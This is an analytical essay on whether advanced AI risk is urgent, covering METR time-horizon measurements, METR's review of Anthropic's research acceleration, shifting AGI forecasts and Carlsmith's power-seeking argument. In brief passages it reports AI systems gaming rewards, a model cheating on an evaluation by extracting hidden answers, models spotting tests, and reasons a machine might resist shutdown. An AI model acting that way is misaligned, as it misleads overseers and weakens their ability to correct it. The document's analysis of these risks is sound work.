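# Justifying urgency about advanced AI risk, and the role of emotion in that judgement

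## What does it mean to call AI risk urgent?

The worry that intelligent machines might escape human control is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised it, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). In 2023 many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same year, governments met at Bletchley Park in England and set up a regular scientific assessment of the most capable systems. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with weapons), malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as labour market disruption.

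Many people who accept that AI risks are real still disagree about whether they are urgent. They disagree partly over facts about AI, and partly because they use "urgent" to make several different claims, or occasionally to express a feeling.

### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, a status it loses as more capable models are released. "General" means that the model can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering questions about chemistry.

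*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It need not involve malice or consciousness. Developers train many systems by rewarding them for results that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite existing systems that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them while pursuing reward. They worry more that a far more capable system could harm people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need.

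In this report, *catastrophe* means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, unless the text names a lesser harm. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly reserved the term "existential risk" for outcomes that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar needlessly high, because it puts enormously violent events in a lesser category whenever humanity would survive them. The objection is a fair warning about the word, since a harm can fall short of catastrophe in this sense and still be terrible.

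A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. The stated ability matters as much as the date, since two people who name different years may simply have different systems in mind.

A *credence* is how probable a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in an AI catastrophe this century thinks it is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten balls. The number is that person's judgement, not a frequency calculated from past cases.

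### Grave, tractable, urgent

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The definition does not include time, so one can show that a risk is grave, meaning likely enough and bad enough to matter, without showing when to act. The claims that something can be done about the risk and that delay would make things worse each need a separate argument.

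Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will strike the Earth in fifty years and kill everyone, and engineers know how to deflect it. The danger is equally grave and the remedy equally certain whether the deflection takes forty years of preparation or one. But forty years of preparation would leave ten years of slack, while one year would leave forty-nine. If the job took one year, a government could put it off for decades and might well do better by waiting, since rockets will presumably improve.

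The ten years of slack are also less safe than they look. If the forty-year job takes a quarter longer than estimated, it will take fifty years and have to begin on the day of the discovery. The same proportional error adds only three months to the one-year job. Long preparation leaves less slack and makes any estimate of that slack less reliable.

If the asteroid were instead due in six months and no rocket could reach it, the threat would be closer than before and just as grave. But building a deflector would not be urgent, because a deflector would do no good however fast anyone built it. Stocking shelters might be very urgent, if shelters could save anybody.

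Russell also uses an asteroid example. His asteroid was on course to hit in 2069, fifty years after he wrote, and he asked whether humanity would wait until 2068 to start work. He answered that it would not, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. This is closer to the situation with AI, where people do not know whether preparation will take one year or forty. The least demanding early step is then to find out how long preparation takes, and this step can be urgent even if the more demanding ones turn out not to be.

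Much writing on AI risk claims only that the risk is grave. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), set out one of the most careful arguments that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. He noted that his main arguments did not depend on when the relevant systems arrived, and that he was not asking which interventions were available or how they compared with work on other problems. A reader could accept all of it and consistently conclude that nothing was worth doing this decade. The 2023 statement goes a little further, since calling something a priority implies that effort would help, but its signatories did not commit to any date or measure.

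### What the claim needs in the case of AI

Calling AI risk urgent means claiming that delaying some particular action would be harmful. The three reasons for this claim are that powerful AI systems may come soon, that they may be dangerous, and that waiting would lose something that would be hard to recover later.

Well-known sceptics have disputed each of these. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, disputed "soon" when he compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current systems, has disputed "dangerous", arguing that machines will have no drive for self-preservation unless people build one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker held that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with any serious risk from AI, in which case little would be lost if nobody raised an early alarm.

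Russell reports all three objections and replies to each. He answers Ng with the asteroid example. In reply to LeCun, he argues that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. He tells Pinker that a safety culture consists of people pointing out ways that things could fail, so it can hardly be a reason for them to keep quiet. The reply to Pinker seems right, but it shows only that somebody has to raise the alarm, not how early. The reply to LeCun depends on how closely future systems will resemble single-minded pursuers of a goal, an empirical question on which researchers still differ.

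The reply to Ng also means that "soon" has to be judged against the time needed to prepare. Thirty years is soon if preparation takes thirty-five, but not if it takes two. People who argue only about when powerful AI will arrive therefore leave out half of the question, which is how long it takes to make such a system safe.

An example with invented numbers shows how the supports for urgency combine. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.5 to powerful systems arriving within fifteen years, 0.2 to their being dangerous if they arrive, and 0.5 to a five-year wait losing something important if both of those hold. Their credence that all three will happen is the product, 0.05. A critic can reduce the product to zero, or nearly zero, by showing that any one of these credences should be that low. Arguing that powerful systems will probably not arrive soon, or will probably not be dangerous, is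 not enough to do this. Whether a one in twenty chance justifies acting then depends on how large the loss would be and what would have to be given up to act. Rendall and colleagues argue, against those who dismiss the scenarios as too improbable or too distant, that with stakes this large it would be foolish to ignore a concern even if one thinks it is probably unfounded.

### Urgent to do what?

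The third support can only be stated for a particular action, because some actions lose more from delay than others. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) explains the main reasons why. Ord called the chief argument for delay nearsightedness. People can understand a threat better, and direct their efforts better, as it gets closer. A person who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

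On the other side, Ord listed kinds of work that gain from an early start. A change of direction saves more the sooner it comes. Skills and organisations are useful for longer if people build them early, and recruiting others multiplies the labour available later. Some research also has to go in stages, each depending on the one before, though Ord was least sure about this effect. He thought it plausible that specific technical research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much.

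Those ratios were guesses based on human-level AI being some 25 to 35 years away. The reasoning behind them has held up better than that timeline. According to Rendall and colleagues, many experts now expect AI to match people across most cognitive tasks within a decade. If those experts are right, the time to which Ord would have postponed specialist research has largely arrived, and his argument for waiting is now a reason to do that research without delay.

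The sharpest disagreement is over whether to slow AI down. Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that developers should proceed slowly enough to bring the risk of extinction down to a negligible level, and suggest under 0.001% per century. Because extinction is permanent, they argue, the benefits lost to delay are small by comparison. Stephen McAleese is more doubtful in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). He argues that a slowdown could do net harm if computer chips kept improving and accumulating in the meantime, so that capabilities jumped when work resumed (a "hardware overhang"). It would also give other dangerous technologies more time to do damage. He considers safety research likely to help under almost any assumptions and unlikely to backfire.

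McAleese could agree with Hendrycks and colleagues on every probability of an AI catastrophe at the current speed of development and still disagree with them about a halt, because they differ on what a halt would do. The value of testing depends heavily on timing, since a test that reveals a dangerous ability after a company has released the model comes too late to stop that release. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A person may therefore reasonably think that better tests are urgent and a halt is not, while someone who has lost hope in tests may think the opposite.

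Even weak evidence can support a modest action. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds scenarios in which AI systems escape control only weakly plausible. It still concludes that regulators should keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible, particularly as models come to act with less supervision. These conclusions are consistent because monitoring is much less burdensome than a ban, and regulators can stop if it proves unnecessary.

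Governments face a harder decision when a measure is difficult to reverse. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The net loss from delay is roughly what is lost by acting later minus what is gained by knowing more, and it will differ for each measure.

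### What an emotion could contribute

The word "urgent" also describes a feeling. Someone can feel pressed for time without having any opinion about timelines, or calmly believe that a year's delay would be ruinous. One has to ask what purpose fear about AI is supposed to serve before asking whether it is reasonable.

Pfister and Böhm (2008), in *The multiplicity of emotions*, describe four functions that emotions perform within decisions. They reject the view, held by many researchers, that emotion is an outside force that disturbs otherwise cool decision-making. Feelings of pleasure and pain supply information for forming preferences, while fear and disgust make fast responses possible. Regret, disappointment and envy direct attention to what is relevant. Guilt, love and anger help people stick to their decisions. Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Affect and decision making*,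 offer a slightly different list, in which feeling acts as information, a spotlight, a motivator and a common currency for comparing unlike things.

For AI risk, it helps to regroup these functions into three. An emotion could *inform a belief about danger*, so that feeling afraid gives a person some reason to think a catastrophe more likely. It could *express how much an outcome matters* to someone. Or it could *move someone to act* and keep them acting. The "information" function in the psychologists' lists fits the second better than the first, since it mostly concerns whether something is good or bad, not how likely it is.

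An emotion may do one of these jobs well and another badly. Suppose a parent reads about human extinction and lies awake in dread. The dread may accurately reflect what the parent stands to lose, but it is not evidence of whether powerful systems will arrive in 2030 or 2080. It may also fail at the third job by leading the parent to avoid the subject altogether. Similarly, anger at a careless company can sustain a campaigner for years, but it is not evidence that the company's model is misaligned.

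The first job is the hardest to do well, partly because feelings can have causes unrelated to their apparent object. Pfister and Böhm cite experiments by Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner in which fear and anger from unrelated sources changed people's judgements of risk. Even strong fear of that kind is not evidence about AI. A safety tester's alarm on seeing a model evade its controls has a better claim to be evidence, because the observation that caused it bears on the danger. But others can examine that observation themselves, and the tester's alarm is at most a reason to do so. Philosophers call fear *fitting* when its object is dangerous, so a fear with an unrelated cause can still be fitting by luck.

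Pfister and Böhm say that the function of fear is speed. Speed is less useful for decisions about AI, which take months or years, than it is when a car swerves onto the pavement. People who want to work on these decisions need a motive that lasts through tedious work, and sudden fear rarely lasts that long.

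## How fast is AI advancing, and how far can forecasts be trusted?

The case for urgency depends on powerful AI arriving soon relative to the time needed to prepare. People who expect this rely mainly on measurements of current systems and forecasts that extend them. Some prominent forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, months after the best-known measurement had stopped working for the strongest models.

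### Time horizons

The measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone.

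To get the number, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task, or has a researcher estimate the length if nobody succeeded. The model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a post on its modelling assumptions simplifies to

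p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with an h of 12 hours and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of three hours. The real curve for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company Anthropic released in February 2026, was shallower than that. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon only a little over one hour. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it should look at the smaller number, and would really want one for 99%, which METR has too few tasks to estimate.

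*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), one member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the current doubling time at 4 months and another at 4.5. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, compared with a little over three when it doubles every seven months.

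However, the 12-hour figure is less certain than the earlier ones. Lee points out that its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate drops to a half, METR needs tasks hard enough that the model fails them, but its suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In January, METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, but only to 31. Once a model passes most of the hard tasks, very different values of h fit its results about equally well, and small choices by the analyst can change the estimate. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

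In another check, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks of under 15 minutes as successes. This could only raise the model's success rate, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The fitted curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for occasional failures on easy tasks, so it could drop more steeply on long ones.

In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these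 a robust measurement. The usable record for the leading models therefore largely ends with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even that estimate could be off by a factor of two in one direction or five in the other.

Even with better statistics, a horizon would be hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project, and warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a professional's day's work. In 2025, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care behind METR's original tasks but thought it a mistake to rate their difficulty by how long people take to do them. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions about timelines from just 14 samples. These are good reasons not to treat a horizon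 as a measure of general ability. They are weaker reasons to doubt the trend, because METR tested weak and strong models the same way and has found similar exponential growth, from different starting levels, in other fields.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside testers see only the models that a company gives them. In September, METR (2026) tried to judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, and had access to one model, Claude Opus 5.5, for ten working days. In a much deeper review from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff surveys. They published their report on 5 November.

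*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the findings at length. The main one is that scores on an index Anthropic uses to combine its models' benchmark results into a single scale have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This wider range presumably allows for doubts about the index itself, which the confidence interval does not cover.

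METR also guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI, but stressed how uncertain this was, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic might have spent unusually heavily on computing for one model, which the writer Benjamin Todd had considered earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Such spending would bring future gains forward without changing the long-run pace. Todd also suggested that Anthropic had been lagging and had caught up, which is harder to dismiss.

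Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR heard that fully autonomous work had contributed little so far. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may also still have to wait just as long for an experiment to run. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to get around the problem by using the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produced, which had risen eightfold. Kwa (2026) found that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model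 he tried, but he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

The report has a serious weakness as public evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but everyone else has to rely on METR's word for its conclusions.

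METR's judgement deserves considerable trust here because it has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, it told the company that its case about automated research was inadequately supported. According to thezvi, METR's team also had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes its report more credible. But the version of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation, attributes the estimate of doubled speed to most of the staff on the project and mentions considerable disagreement among them.

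Some of the other limits would make the speed-up look larger than it was. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If it was a fifth below the company's normal rate, the same recent progress would be about 1.5 times normal instead of 1.9. However, METR notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that the index has at times understated the growth in AI's practical effects. The review covered only Anthropic, so OpenAI and Google might be speeding up more, less, or not at all.

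### Recursive self-improvement

The speed-up at Anthropic matters beyond the company because it could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same with little human help. The Indian Express defines the term more strictly, as a system designing and developing its successor with no human intervention. By October 2026, neither had happened at Anthropic, where humans still ran the research. People disagree about whether AI assistance with research will lead to recursive self-improvement, and how quickly.

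Faster AI progress now does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation halves the time needed to build the next. The generations would take 12 months, then six, then three, and any number of them would fit within two years. But if improvements also became twice as hard to find with each generation, the two effects would cancel and every generation would take 12 months. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" think the first effect will outweigh the second for long enough to matter.

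METR saw no evidence that new algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training and experiments would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so outsiders are least able to check the part of the report most directly relevant to recursive self-improvement.

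One possible bottleneck is judgement about what to work on. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. They cannot easily do the same for choosing a research direction, where success is vague and may take months to show. On 20 November METR published relevant new tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

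METR tested only two kinds of task, using public models, while Anthropic's fastest progress came from unreleased models. Even so, designing a useful evaluation is an ordinary part of AI research. If models keep failing at it while their coding improves, faster coding will help researchers a great deal without replacing them.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply in 2027. The scenario described one way things could go, not a forecast of the most likely date. The group's later forecasts concern three milestones. An *Automated Coder* exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when the company would rather have only automated researchers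 than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | median late 2029 | median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | median mid-2028 | median mid-2030 |
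| August 2026 | Automated Coder | median November 2027 | median January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

By the start of 2026, the two forecasters expected even the easiest milestone to come years later than the events of *AI 2027*. They then moved that date earlier three times. The change in the last row is bigger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder. In August Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI roughly as fast as they can. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause by the leading companies would not prove it wrong.

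The April revision rested partly on new measurements and partly on judgement. METR had released its larger task suite, and new models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo had also estimated that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and he cut that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Nobody has observed what horizon such a system would need, or knows whether any horizon would be enough.

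The group made the same point in August, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and turned to a different method. They started from the *uplift* that AI gives to programmers, where an uplift of 2 means working twice as fast, and assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. He took 1.04 to be roughly the lowest plausible uplift today. Starting from 1.04 requires nearly nine doublings and gives a date in the spring of 2030. This pessimistic start delays the date by only about two years because the calculation assumes that growth stays exponential throughout. If growth slows, the date could be much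 later.

METR's report on Anthropic then overturned the group's model within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the report to estimate that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They now gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

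A forecaster who revised a forecast to take account of METR's report would deserve more trust than one who ignored it. But revisions that follow a predictable pattern would show unreliability. If a group moves its dates later every year, it should have given later dates to begin with, and readers can correct for the habit. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier, roughly as one would expect from people following noisy evidence. In August its members judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a respectable record for such a detailed story.

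The November revision deserves less confidence than the earlier ones. The group's model had just produced a badly wrong forecast, and the group looked for the cause without reaching a firm conclusion. It then kept the model and selected the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Those futures were rare in the simulations, and the model had already failed to predict the present, so there is not much reason to trust them as forecasts of next year. The group also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. But several of them used Anthropic's own figures for how much AI helps its staff, so their agreement is weaker support than if they were independent.

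The revision also depends heavily on the middle of METR's range. If Anthropic's true speed-up is 1.3, and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI has made progress only about 1.24 times as fast. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to thezvi, so the result would be much less surprising. METR said a figure near 1.3 would not surprise it. Lifland and colleagues were right to respond to the report, but they made a large revision based on one estimate whose main evidence is not public.

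Medians also don't show how unsure these forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### Later dates and other definitions

Other forecasters have expected a longer wait. The experts in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", and its forecasters expect the weaker system first.

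That order follows from the definitions. The weaker system has to pass a set of tests on a computer, while the stronger one must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. Some people use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) more loosely, though it usually means AI that can learn and reason like a human. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on roughly that moment as the creation of AGI, as Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra had scored 99.9% on a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, but only 62.7% with the neutral software set-up that the test's organisers use to compare models. The organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Brockman's date and the survey's 2047 describe different things, so a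 person could accept both.

Different definitions don't explain the whole disagreement. Outperforming people on nearly all tasks is a demanding standard, but so is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and the AI Futures Project gives that a 35–65% chance before 2028. Part of the remaining gap may come from the project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows down. Much of it may arise because the experts answered about three years before METR's report, and some may have changed their minds since. The rest is disagreement about how AI will develop.

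In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam makes one of the better-informed cases that AI is advancing more slowly than forecast. He compared the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that AI completed much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark suggests. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. He concluded that the gap between benchmarks and real work was widening.

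This is better evidence about ordinary research than any benchmark, because the work is real and often messy. It is also compatible with what METR found. METR's figure concerned well-specified tasks at Anthropic, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published enough detail. Models could well be improving twice as fast on problems with checkable answers while the rest of a researcher's job changes slowly. Naam also says the forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate". Their record is good on the near-term growth of measured abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about when those abilities will amount to an automated researcher, because those forecasts rely on guessed thresholds.

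The case for urgency depends less on an exact date than on the chance that powerful systems arrive before people have prepared. If a safety measure needs five years, work begun in August 2026 would finish in August 2031. In August 2026, all three forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave at least even odds of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Someone who finds the survey's 2047 more believable would give powerful systems a much lower chance of arriving within those five years. Naam's data give a reason to prefer the lower number, but not to put it near zero, because the tasks at OpenAI were still getting longer. None of these measurements can show whether such systems would be dangerous, so someone who accepts a substantial chance of early arrival still has to consider that question separately.

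## Does rapid progress mean that catastrophe is near?

After METR published its report on Anthropic, some safety researchers warned more sharply about danger as well as speed. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that if AI research becomes self-reinforcing, she expects the resulting systems to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) includes her remark and several others, but cautions that many of the premises behind them remain hotly contested. Even within the AI safety community, the usual view is that such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

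Cotra was describing what the systems could do. A system that could overpower people might not try to, and people might stop it before it could succeed. We can't tell from faster progress alone whether a system would try or whether people would stop it in time.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith finished the first version of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT. His figures are out of date, but his method is still useful because he assigned a separate probability to each step between capable AI and catastrophe. He considered APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain from power over people.

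Each credence in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and all of them concern the years up to 2070.

| Premise | Credence | Effect of faster progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Raises the credence directly |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Raises it if the most useful systems turn out to be planners |
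| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Leaves less time to solve the problem |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Leaves less time to learn from smaller failures |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Leaves less time to correct it |
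| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. If a permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe by definition, the last premise is unnecessary and the product is 5.4%.

Suppose that progress since 2021 has made it certain that APS systems will be possible. Replacing 0.65 with 1 raises the product to 7.9%. Treating it as certain that companies would want to build these systems raises it further to 9.9%, slightly less than double Carlsmith's original figure. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the systems would seek power and whether people could stop them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as a longer list of claims, also treats timelines as a precondition and lists misalignment and power-seeking separately.

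Speed also affects these other premises, but less directly. Carlsmith gave only 40% to alignment being much harder partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on it. Someone who expects APS systems by 2030 cannot count on having that much time. Carlsmith also expected a good number of "warning shots", meaning smaller failures that would prompt a response, and he thought a total loss of control less likely if abilities grew slowly. Competition could shorten the time further. Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States tries to reach human-level AI before China, it risks a race to the bottom on safety practices. If someone raised the three middle credences for such reasons from 0.40, 0.65 and 0.40 to 0.50, 0.75 and 0.50, and treated the first two premises as certain, the product would be about 18%. The increases are invented, but on these figures, having less time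 to prepare could matter as much as the arrival of the systems.

Faster progress can also make a catastrophe come sooner without making it more likely overall. Carlsmith's 5% estimate covered nearly half a century. If APS systems arrive around 2030 instead of 2060, much of that risk could fall in the 2030s.

### Can splitting the argument make the answer too low?

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He left the six original credences in place, so readers cannot tell which he would have raised.

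The new total might be closer to what he should have said at the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has warned of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which a person splits a claim into many steps, gives each a modest-looking probability and multiplies them into a tiny one. People hesitate to go much above 90% for any single claim about the future. Six premises at 90% multiply to 53%, while six at 98% multiply to 89%, so slightly underestimating each step can make a very likely conclusion seem only about as likely as not.

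People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the probability of a later one. To estimate how likely humanity would be to lose control altogether, one has to picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning, and where governments have probably been slow or divided. Someone who pictures today's governments facing the problem for the first time will give too low a probability.

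Carlsmith discussed these dangers, and added that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. He thought this might justify adding a percentage point or two. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admitted that this was weak reassurance, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps. He also noted that a short argument can hide conditions that a longer one would bring out.

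Other doubts would push his figure down. Carlsmith suspected that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out wrong, and most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The 5% figure is therefore best read as a rough summary of one careful person's opinion. The structure of the argument is more useful, because it shows what other evidence one would need.

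### What the agents did in July 2026

Some of that evidence may have come from two incidents in July 2026 involving *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

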